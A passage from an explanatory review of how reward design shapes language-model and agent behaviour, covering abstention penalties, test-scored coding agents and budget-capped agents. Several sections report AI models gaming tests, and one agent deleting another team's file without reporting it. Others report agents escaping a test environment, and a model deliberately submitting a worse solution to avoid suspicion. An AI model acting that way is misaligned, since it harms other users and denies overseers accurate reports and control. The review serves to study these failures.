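The simplest fix is to state the penalty in the prompt and leave training unchanged. Kalai and colleagues tried this with the same four models, and all of them declined more often as the stated threshold rose. With a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. But the models still answered too often at penalties of 3 and 9. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at those penalties, so they would have done better by never answering.

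Other models hardly adjusted at all. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave eleven models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 or 100 per error. Whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, answering raises the expected score only above 99% confidence, and a model that is wrong on a tenth of questions loses an average of about 9 points per question. Stating the penalty did not stop models from guessing too often in either experiment, but they responded somewhat in one and hardly at all in the other, perhaps because the experiments used different questions and mostly different models.

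Models can fail to abstain even when they have information about which questions they can answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found this in ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each model wrote its first word, the study measured how far its strongest tendency to begin an answer exceeded its strongest tendency to begin an "I don't know". When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, this difference was larger for the answerable question about 81% of the time. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

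Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. The components that favor answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favor abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. A small classifier based on these components made the right choice 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did on their own.

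These results suggest that the models already have a signal that a question has no answer, which a better reward could train them to use. They do not show that pass/fail reward caused the bias towards guessing, since the experimenters did not vary how the models were trained. The models also leaned towards abstaining on 32% of the answerable questions, so they did not always err towards guessing. The signal may also be little help when a question has an answer but the model gets it wrong.

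### Training with a penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues next put the penalty into the reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 80,000 logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and the others always lie. A correct solution scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and an error scored 0, -1, -2, -5, -10 or -20, depending on the training run. The runs differed only in this penalty, apart from small changes to the zero-penalty run.

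With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1 to 5, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. Abstaining at random would also have reduced errors, but the abstention rates would have been similar for easy and hard puzzles. At a penalty of 20, the model abstained on every puzzle.

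The same method gave less clear-cut results on difficult competition mathematics with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B. Without a penalty, the model solved 88.6% of problems and got 11.4% wrong. A penalty of 1 cut errors to 6.25% and left 87.6% correct, a very good trade for almost any user. A penalty of 10 cut errors to 2.75%, but the model then abstained on 34% of problems and solved only about 63%. If an error really does lose 10 points, that model is still the best of the three, averaging about 0.35 against 0.25 for the penalty-1 model and −0.25 for the model trained without a penalty.

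A developer therefore has to know before training roughly how serious errors will be. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to avoid this by training a single model under varying penalties and stating the penalty in each prompt. The model became only slightly more cautious as the stated penalty rose, and it did not match models that were each trained with a single penalty.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, fixed the penalty at 1 and varied the reward for "I don't know" instead. If abstaining earns r, answering pays above a confidence of (1 + r)/2. They trained two small models on four-option medical exam questions, with these results:

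| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence needed | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10.3 / 41 |

The formula accounts for much of this pattern. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at an abstention reward of −0.5 the models had no reason to abstain, and neither did. Granite got 46.8% right before training when it had to answer everything. A model that cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones should abstain on every question once the required confidence exceeds its average accuracy. Granite had some ability to tell good answers from bad, since at a reward of 0 it answered about a fifth of the questions and got 71%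 of those right. When it abstained on every question at a reward of 0.3, it lost only about 0.03 points per question. Always answering "I don't know" can therefore be close to the best response to the reward, even though it makes the model useless. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points in the table mean little.

On open-ended mathematics, the reward alone did not teach Granite to abstain. Before training, it said "I don't know" on only 0.03% of problems, so training had almost no abstentions to reinforce. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained the model on examples in which they had replaced 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". After further reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39% of problems, but only 57% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 66% for the model that always answered. The two runs used different abstention rewards,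 so the training on edited examples may not explain the whole difference.

### When a penalty stops the learning

A penalty can also discourage a model from trying problems that it could have learned to solve. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, trained Qwen3-8B on 400 mathematics problems with a hard limit of about 4,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attempt that reached the limit without a finished answer scored 0. They then tested each version on 500 new problems:

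| Reward in training | Right | Wrong | No valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.6% | 10.6% | 60.8% |
| Pass/fail | 41.4% | 18.9% | 39.7% |
| Penalty of 0.25 | 33.8% | 15.6% | 50.6% |
| Penalty of 1 | 29.4% | 10.2% | 60.4% |
| Penalty of 1, with an "I don't know" option | 33.4% | 18.2% | 48.4% |

The model trained with a penalty of 1 ended up almost the same as the untrained model. It ran out of space on 58.2% of problems, compared with 36.1% after pass/fail training. Adding an explicit "I don't know" option did not fix this, since the model used it on only 0.6% of these questions.

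The training method, a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), partly explains this. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose that, of eight attempts at a hard problem, three are wrong and five run out of space. Under pass/fail reward, all eight score 0 and nothing changes. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the average falls to −0.375. The unfinished attempts still score 0, which is now above average, so training makes them more likely even though none of the eight attempts was correct.

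Chen and Li prove that training favours unfinished attempts whenever the share of finished answers that are right is below L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. The same threshold determines when a confident answer is worth giving. Below it, not answering is the better choice at the model's current ability, but a model has to attempt hard problems to get better at them. In a simplified mathematical model with a penalty of 1 and a starting success rate of 20%, an agent that at first attempts half the problems eventually learns to solve them all. An agent that at first attempts a quarter of them soon stops trying, and its success rate stalls at about 31%.

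This is a serious objection to penalties early in training, but the experiment was a harsh test of them. Each penalised version had one training run of only 50 updates. Unfinished answers received no penalty, whereas Mohamadi and colleagues gave them half the error penalty, so their model could not avoid being penalised by leaving answers unfinished. Their puzzle model with a penalty of 10 also became extremely cautious, abstaining on 97% of easy puzzles at around step 80, but this rate had fallen to 10% by step 300. Some of Chen and Li's models might also have recovered with longer training.

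Pass/fail training did not give better results on every measure. On Omni-MATH, a harder set of problems, the penalised model's right answers exceeded its wrong ones by 5.3 percentage points, while the pass/fail model had slightly more wrong answers than right ones. Even on the easier set, the penalised model would be the better of the two for a user who loses more than about 1.4 times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one.

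Chen and Li's third option is to train with pass/fail reward and then decide separately which answers to show. Their filter scores each token in an answer by how improbable the model rated it when writing, averages the highest tenth of those scores, and withholds the answer if the average is too high. They set the cut-off using other problems with known solutions, aiming for wrong answers on no more than 6.5% of problems. On the easier set, the filtered model got 33.9% right and 7.1% wrong, with more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the penalised model. On Omni-MATH, the filter cut wrong answers from 30.3% to 5.8%, but it also cut right answers from 29.3% to 16.7%.

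The comparison remained favourable when they gave the penalised models the same kind of filter. A developer can also change the cut-off without retraining. But the 6.5% target holds only on average, and only if the problems in deployment resemble those used to set the cut-off.

### Scoring stated confidence

Another way to keep a model trying is to let it answer every question but require it to state its confidence, and to reward it for stating it accurately. Damani and colleagues do this by adding a Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

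c − (q − c)².

A correct answer given with full confidence earns 1, a wrong one given with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong one given with zero confidence earns 0. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q equals p, where it comes to p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. Even a very doubtful answer given this way earns slightly more than zero on average, so it does no worse on average than giving no answer.

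The logarithmic score would not work in place of the Brier score. It also rewards accurate confidence, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. Under this score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0. The model would do better to give an answer it knew to be wrong than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

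With the Brier score, calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 under pass/fail reward to 0.03, while accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%. On six unfamiliar question sets, calibration error fell from 0.46 to 0.21, still high enough that a user who relies on the model's stated confidence on a new kind of question will often be misled. Damani and colleagues also got much of the gain without changing the reward, by training a second model to judge the pass/fail model's answers. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the unfamiliar sets.

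When a model states its confidence, whoever uses the answer can choose the threshold for accepting it, so one model can serve people with different losses from errors. The resulting decisions may be less exact for any one of them, however. On competition mathematics, Mohamadi and colleagues compared their penalty-trained models with a model trained to state its confidence, which abstained when its confidence was below the relevant threshold. The two approaches did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but the penalty-trained models did better when errors were penalized.

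A confidence figure also protects only people who act on it. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence would have no calibration error. Some users ignore low-confidence warnings, and withholding the answer may be safer for them.

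## Coding agents scored by whether the tests pass

Programmers check their work with tests, short programs that run a piece of code on a known input and compare the result with the right answer. Developers of language models also use test results as a reward. They give a model a bug description and a copy of the software, let it read files, run commands and edit code, and then run the tests. The attempt earns 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. This reward costs little and needs no human judge.

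A coding agent runs commands as it works, so it can do harm before anyone has looked at the result, whereas a wrong answer to a factual question does harm only if somebody relies on it. Yet very different outcomes all score 0. An agent gets 0 if it tries its best and fails, if it works out that the task can't be done and explains why, which might save the user a day, or if it fails and also wipes a colleague's files that no test checks.

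### A 5% chance of passing

Suppose an agent has run out of careful ways to fix a bug. It can stop and explain what it found, or rebuild a database that another team also uses. Rebuilding has a 5% chance of making the tests pass and a 20% chance of destroying the other team's records. Suppose also that, to the people involved, a working fix is worth 1, losing the records is worth −2, and a report is worth 0 (probably a little more). On average, rebuilding is worth 0.05 − 0.2 × 2 = −0.35, so the agent should stop. But the tests cover only the bug, so rebuilding scores 0.05 on average and stopping scores 0.

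The rebuild is a long shot, and the reward favours it however valuable the records are. If the developer subtracted a penalty for destroyed records, stopping would score better once the penalty exceeded

0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25,

the chance of passing divided by the chance of damage. A penalty just above 0.25 would still be too low in other cases. With a 30% chance of passing, the rebuild would score about 0.25 on average although it would be worth −0.10 to the people involved. A penalty of 2, the real loss, gets both decisions right.

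A 5% chance of passing also produces successes often enough for training to reinforce them. With eight attempts per GRPO group, at least one passes in about a third of groups. Training then reinforces everything the agent did in that attempt, including the rebuild, and some methods give rare successes extra weight.

### Tasks with no honest solution

It is hard to measure how far an agent will go to pass the tests on ordinary tasks, because a passing patch may be honest. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by building tasks that no honest patch could pass. They took 103 algorithm problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 bug fixes in real software from SWE-bench, and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written description. In one version a single test required a wrong value, and in the other the tests required two different results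 from the same code. For the bug fixes, they confirmed that both the original correct patch and the unchanged code failed the altered tests.

The agent had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was faulty. An agent that passed had therefore broken the instructions, usually by changing the tests or writing code that detected them and returned the results needed to pass.

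On bug-fixing tasks whose tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 about 50% and o3 49%. When one test had a wrong value instead, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the bug-fixing tasks but only 2.9% of the algorithm problems. Some of the 76% may be honest confusion, since a programmer who finds that one test disagrees with the description might reasonably suspect the description. That mistake isn't possible when the tests contradict each other, so the 54% is better evidence of cheating.

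Stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating much more on the algorithm problems than on the bug fixes. It cheated on up to 92% of the contradictory algorithm problems with looser instructions and 1% with the strictest, while its rate on the bug fixes fell only from 66% to 54%. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) also found mixed effects in 22 models attempting cybersecurity challenges. Explicit prohibitions and a warning of automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under some of the stricter instructions.

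Letting the agent stop early worked better for some models. In the standard set-up, an agent whose patch failed received the test results and had to try again, up to ten times. Zhong and colleagues added an option to request human help, which ended the run at once. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory bug fixes fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

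An agent that purely maximised its chance of passing would never have asked for help, because that can't pass a test. GPT-5 and o3 evidently had a strong tendency to get the tests to pass, but they mostly didn't act on it once stopping was a normal option. Adding that option lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks only slightly.

### Rates in late 2026

Newer models cheat much less on some tests. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It shows the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the launch, lists the figures for the two Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

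| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% and GPT-5's 54% aren't comparable, so they don't show that OpenAI has nearly solved the problem. An agent can usually succeed honestly on an ordinary task, but Zhong and colleagues had removed that possibility. The spread between models on the same scenarios is more informative, and suggests that high rates are not an unavoidable result of training capable agents. Which part of each developer's training made the difference can't be determined from Gray Swan's figures.

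According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Gray Swan counts both rigging tests and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected as cheating. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

Other evidence of damage is mostly anecdotal. InternetUA recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts. An automatic classifier labelled 622 of them as destructive actions and 45 as tampering with tests, and rated 121 of the incidents as severe (irreversible or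 critical harm). Nobody has verified the reports. Users also notice a deleted folder sooner than a rigged test, so the collection can't show which is more common or how often either happens.

### Is cheating a long shot?

Coding agents rig patches mostly because of what the tests measure, and rounding the result to pass or fail has little to do with it. If an honest patch has a 40% chance of passing and a rigged one has 90%, the rigged one has a higher and more predictable average score, so even the most risk-averse agent would choose it. A graded reward that counted the tests passed would favour it as well.

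In *ImpossibleBench*, models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy, a further hint that agents don't cheat as a last resort. Zhong and colleagues suggest that on harder tasks an agent may need more time to understand the code before it can find even a shortcut.

Deleting the cache file, by contrast, was a sure way to free up space, so the agent took no risk with its own result. It gambled that nobody needed the file, and the other team bore the loss. Limited liability of this kind can do serious harm even if the agent never prefers an uncertain score to a certain one.

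In the database example, passing the tests and causing damage are both uncertain, but none of these experiments varies the two probabilities separately. We therefore can't infer from their high cheating rates how often an agent would risk harming someone else for a 5% chance of success. A direct test would give agents a tool with stated odds of fixing the bug and of destroying something, along with an easy way to stop. The experimenters could then compare agents rewarded only for passing the tests with agents also penalized for damage.

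### Whether training is the cause

An agent might rig a test because training rewarded it for doing so, because it had read about programmers doing so, or because the situation encouraged it. The situation clearly matters. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Training can't explain this difference, which comes from what the agents saw.

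Training alone can also produce this behaviour. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, describes models trained by reinforcement learning on four games with built-in loopholes. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Sometimes their ordinary performance held steady or improved, so a developer who tracked only that would have seen nothing wrong.

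Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader, the program that scores it, will reward. A model that serves the grader behaves the same as one that serves the user whenever the grader rewards what the user wants, so the experimenters set the two in conflict. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and training manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task. Any difference in behaviour between the copies measures how far the model follows the grader.

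They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. In the test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
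| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. It also grew, but by less, across 14 coding evaluations in which the invented preferences concerned harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents described conflicts between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and European law, the gaps changed comparatively little during training, so it is unlikely that the later model had simply become better at acting on anything it read.

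This is the best available evidence that reinforcement learning can turn a reward rule into a disposition, but it comes from a single run, and the same rule scored every version, so they differ only in how much training they had. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The effect may depend on the amount or kind of training, or on the model.

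Following the grader is also different from cheating. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could rig its tests but does the work properly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch the cheating. Such a model behaves well as long as it expects a check. A penalty for damage would restrain it where it believed somebody was measuring damage, but perhaps nowhere else. A model that had picked up a habit of rigging tests might keep doing so even where cheating reduced its reward.

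A model can develop a habit of that kind without reasoning about reward. Suppose 10% of its attempts are reckless, and that reckless attempts pass 6% of the time while careful ones pass 5% of the time. If training made each kind of attempt more common in exact proportion to its success rate, regardless of any damage it did, the odds of recklessness would grow by a fifth in every round. Reckless attempts would make up 12% of all attempts after one round and about half after twelve.

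Researchers have begun to measure this process in real training. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a December 2026 paper led by the safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common, and reports checking it on several models and training set-ups. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates the basic effect with a small artificial policy that chooses among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The experimenters gave the actions a trait that was correlated with their quality but was not part of the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

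This work makes it plausible that scoring agents by tests alone makes reckless habits more common wherever those habits help an agent pass. It doesn't establish that such scoring is why any particular agent deleted a file.

### Scoring more than the pass

Developers can change the reward for a failed attempt in several ways. The table shows three of them for the database example, along with a harmless attempt that has the same 5% chance of passing.

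| Reward rule | Rebuild the database | Harmless attempt | Stop and report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| A failed attempt loses 0.1 | −0.045 | −0.045 | 0 |
| A report earns 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Destroyed records lose 2 | −0.35 | 0.05 | 0 |

All three changes stop the rebuild. Penalizing failure or rewarding a report also stops the harmless attempt, which was worth making. Penalizing damage stops only the rebuild, but it is the hardest of the three to put into practice because someone has to detect the damage.

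Partial credit addresses a different fault, which is that pass/fail reward favors long shots. Suppose an honest patch is certain to pass six tests out of ten, while a wild rewrite passes all ten 5% of the time and none otherwise. Under pass/fail reward, the rewrite has the higher expected reward, 0.05 against 0. If the reward is instead the share of tests passed, the patch earns 0.6 and the rewrite still averages 0.05, so the agent no longer gains by taking the long shot. But partial credit also rewards an agent for each test it rigs, and it encourages the agent to pass the easy tests and leave the one that matters. For example, a payment system that passes nine tests out of ten but charges customers twice would earn 90% of the full reward despite a serious fault.

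Rewarding agents for reporting failure has better experimental support, since merely allowing GPT-5 and o3 to report it sharply reduced their cheating. But those models weren't rewarded for their reports. Rewarding reports gives an agent a reason to declare hard tasks impossible, much as a language model can learn to answer "I don't know" to everything. A developer can limit this by mixing solvable tasks with impossible ones like those in *ImpossibleBench* and rewarding reports only when they are correct. Even then, an agent that can break its working environment could make a solvable task impossible and be rewarded for reporting it.

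Penalties for side effects are only as good as the monitoring behind them. Suppose rigging a test earns 1 if nobody notices and −L if a monitor catches it, and that the monitor catches a share q of cases. Rigging still beats stopping unless L is greater than

(1 − q)/q.

Zhong and colleagues had language models read the records of successful cheats. These monitors caught 86–89% of the cheats on the algorithm problems, so a penalty of about 0.16 would be enough to deter cheating there. They caught only 42–65% on the bug fixes, where the penalty would have to be about 1.4 with the weakest monitor. In one missed case, the agent said its change kept the software compatible with older versions, and the monitor accepted the explanation.

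Those detection rates come from agents not trained against the monitor. Training with the penalty would reward cheats that the monitor missed, so the rates would probably fall. Højmark and colleagues cite a worrying example from the Claude Mythos system card, Anthropic's published report on the model's tests. A model had obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

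Some damage is easier to check for than an agent's intentions. A developer can copy the whole environment before an attempt and compare it afterwards, which would catch the deleted cache file. The comparison wouldn't detect changes in systems outside the copy, and penalizing every change would also punish necessary work. For an irreversible action such as deleting shared records, withholding permission is safer than setting a penalty and relying on the agent to have learned to avoid the action.

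### Errors priced in money

A more ambitious repair is to score the whole outcome in money. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, built a test in which an agent audits the tax filings of invented Brazilian companies. Each false alarm costs R$250, for the hours someone spends checking it. Each missed defect costs the expected fine. For defects that take judgement to spot, such as a tax credit the company wasn't entitled to, that cost is

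a × 1.75 × v,

where v is the sum involved, a is the chance that the authorities act on it, and 1.75 covers the sum itself plus a 75% fine. Take a as 15%, the middle of the three values they use. Missing a R$40,000 defect then costs R$10,500, so an agent should report its suspicion if there is even a 2.4% chance of being right. A R$400 defect costs only R$105, and a report is worthwhile only above about 70%. The same 5% hunch is therefore worth reporting in the first case and worth keeping quiet about in the second, a distinction that no single pass mark can draw.

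The prices can be wrong, however. In one exploratory comparison over 60 companies, adding a language model to a strong set of fixed rules found 9 more real defects and raised 123 more false alarms. It lowered the average loss by R$679, though the true effect could be zero, and it made the result worse for 45 of the 54 companies whose results changed. If a false alarm really cost more than about R$581, instead of the assumed R$250, adding the model would lose money on average, and an agent trained on the R$250 figure would learn to raise too many false alarms.

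A detailed reward also doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn from it. Theodoro and Theodoro first trained a model of 8 billion parameters to imitate verified audits, and it produced perfectly formatted audits with no findings of its own. They then trained it on a priced reward with GRPO, which has nothing to reinforce if every attempt reports nothing and so loses the same amount. They corrected the set-up enough for training to run, but the model still reported no findings of its own in any of 30 test episodes and lost exactly as much money as before.

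A developer can work out how much a missed defect matters by assigning a value to each error, but reinforcement learning can train a model to find defects more often only if the model already finds them occasionally.

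## Agents whose budget can run out

Penalizing each error works only if the agent's score can fall by the full penalty. If the episode ends when the agent's budget runs out, the score can't fall by more than what is left in the budget. A trading program with $1,000 left can make a $50,000 mistake, but its score will fall by only $1,000 and the episode will end.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues built their model for agents in this position. It extends the setting of *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022), in which a gambler chooses repeatedly among options with unknown odds and must stop when the money runs out. In the extended version the agent knows the odds. It starts a round with a budget b, picks an action, and gets a result R, which may be a gain or a loss. Its reward for the round is

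max(−b, R).

This clipped reward equals R unless the loss is larger than the budget, in which case it equals −b. The budget changes by the same amount, and play stops if it reaches zero. The agent maximises the total over a fixed number of rounds, so with budget b its value is

v(b) = E[max(−b, R)] + E[v(b′)],

where E means an average over the possible results, b′ is the budget in the next round, and v(0) is zero. The first term is the limited-liability part, which favours risk, and the second is the continuation value, which favours caution.

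The balance between the terms depends on the budget and the number of rounds left. An agent with a small budget and few rounds left has almost nothing to lose, so it gambles. If it has a small budget but many rounds left, running out would make it miss all the later rounds, so it chooses the safe action even when that earns less on average. An agent whose budget would survive losing every remaining round can ignore both effects and pick the action with the highest average result.

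### A dollar and three rounds

One of the paper's examples is small enough to solve by hand. The agent has $1 and three rounds to play. In each round it can take a sure dollar or flip a fair coin to win or lose $10. A flip gains nothing on average, so an agent that bore all its losses would always take the dollar.

The solution starts with the last round. An agent holding b dollars can take the dollar and finish with b + 1. If it holds $10 or less and flips, it finishes with b + 10 dollars half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of (b + 10)/2. Flipping is therefore better on average whenever b is below 8. With $1, for example, flipping gives an average of $5.50, while taking the dollar gives $2.

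With two rounds left, an agent that began with the sure dollar holds $2, and either choice is worth $6.50. An agent that began by winning a flip holds $11. Taking the dollar twice more would give it $13. If it flips again, it will have either $21, which becomes $22 with a sure dollar in the last round, or $1, which is worth $5.50, as calculated above. The average is $13.75, so it flips. Falling to $1 is less bad than it looks because the agent can then flip again and lose at most that $1.

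Taking the sure dollar in the first round is therefore worth $6.50. Flipping gives a half chance of a position worth $13.75, which averages $6.875, so a perfectly rational agent flips.

An agent that loses the first flip owes $10 but has only $1, so the account's owner has to cover the other $9. Under the agent's best plan, this happens 62.5% of the time, either at once or after a win followed by two losses. Counting these debts, the plan leaves the owner with an average of $1.25, compared with $4 from taking three sure dollars. The agent's score averages $6.875 because it leaves out the debts, which average $5.625.

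The same method works for longer games that start with $1:

| Rounds | Value if the agent flips first | Value if it takes the dollar first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 6.88 | 6.50 |
| 5 | 7.72 | 7.63 |
| 8 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 9 | 9.50 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 11.00 |

The two openings also tie at two, four, six and seven rounds. The sure dollar is strictly better only from nine rounds on, because the remaining rounds are then worth too much to risk on a coin flip.

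### What five models chose

Jarne Ornia and colleagues described this game to five language models released in 2024 and 2025 and asked each what it would do first. They also asked the three that were reasoning models to answer the three-round version quickly, without thinking.

| Model | Three rounds, with time to think | Ten rounds, with time to think | Three rounds, answering fast |
|---|---|---|---|
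| OpenAI o3 | Flip | Dollar | Dollar |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Flip | Dollar | Dollar |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Flip | Dollar | Dollar |
| GPT-4o | Dollar | Dollar | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Dollar | Dollar | – |

The pattern fits the theory, since the models that could do the calculation found the gamble, and only where it was advantageous. o3 gave both values correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro derived them step by step. That would be an uncomfortable result because it suggests that better reasoning makes an agent more likely to exploit a cap on its losses.

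But the evidence is thin. The paper shows one answer to each prompt, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues say they did not aim for statistically significant results. The written answers also have problems that the table doesn't show. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a "careful calculation" without showing one. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted a lost flip as a $10 loss even when the budget was smaller than that. Under that rule, the sure dollar is best in a game of any length, yet the same model had chosen the flip in the three-round game. It therefore interpreted the game differently in its two answers.

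The prompt can be read both ways. A player who loses a flip must "pay up", and play stops when the money runs out, but the rules don't specify whether the unpaid $9 counts. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both described ending at −$9, and if that debt counts, the sure dollar is the right choice. Their answers may reflect a different assumption about the debt as much as weaker reasoning.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues published the paper at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, and nobody seems to have published a replication. A useful replication would state the debt rule explicitly and repeat each prompt many times.

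### Why a larger penalty fails

A developer who sees the agent flipping might raise the loss from $10 to $1,000. In a single round with $1 in hand, this changes nothing, because the agent's clipped reward for losing is −$1 either way. Over three rounds, it changes the agent's play only after a win. An agent with $11 would now lose all $11 on a bad flip instead of $10, so it doesn't flip again. Its best plan is worth $6.50 and still includes one flip, so it goes broke half the time, as before. If the $1,000 is a real loss, the owner is now far worse off.

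When the reward is clipped, a penalty can take only the money an agent still has. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that penalising bad outcomes is ineffective here and that the only option is to encourage good ones. That is true as long as the reward stays clipped, but the clipping is often the developer's choice. Without it, a developer can subtract $9 from the score of an agent whose account is empty, even though a creditor couldn't collect $9 from a bankrupt company.

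Charging the agent for the full loss removes the problem in the coin game. Starting with a flip is then worth at most $2, compared with $4 for taking three sure dollars, so the agent never flips at any budget or horizon. This is hard in practice because someone has to keep measuring losses after the episode ends, and the training program has to link them to the action that caused them.

A fixed penalty for running out of budget would be easier to apply. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) tests agents that weigh the penalty for ruin against the budget they expect to have after 500 rounds. They become cautious near the end, when the penalty is large compared with the few rewards they can still collect. The capped agent in the coin game instead gambles as time runs out.

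A flat penalty for ruin, however, ignores how much harm was done. For the AI assistant whose user has 10 points of satisfaction left, the extreme answer does more harm when it fails but drives the user away half as often as the moderate one, so any flat penalty for losing the user increases the extreme answer's advantage. A penalty above 160 points does stop the assistant from choosing the extreme answer, but the assistant then asks vaguely for more detail, which gains a guaranteed 1 point. Penalizing each answer for the harm beyond the first 10 points makes the moderate answer score best again.

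#### A longer horizon

A developer can also make the agent care about more rounds, which raises the continuation value and so increases what the agent loses if its budget runs out. Nine rounds are enough to stop the agent from taking the risky action in the coin game, but in an example where Jarne Ornia and colleagues vary the horizon, it stops only somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. They estimate that the extra time needed grows with the value at stake and shrinks as the safe action's survival advantage grows. Planning that far ahead may take more computation than a developer has available.

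Continuation value, like a flat charge, doesn't distinguish between small and large overruns, since an agent loses the same future whether its losses exceed its budget by $1 or by $1 million. For the assistant with 10 points, a longer conversation makes the extreme answer more attractive relative to the moderate one, because the extreme answer succeeds more often and success with either leads to the same position. Only the vague question becomes more attractive relative to the extreme answer, because it never drives the user away.

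A fixed horizon discourages gambling less as the end of the episode approaches. An agent that is nearly broke with three rounds left has the same reason to gamble no matter how many rounds it has already played. The restraint would last only if the horizon kept moving forward.

#### Paying for the safe option

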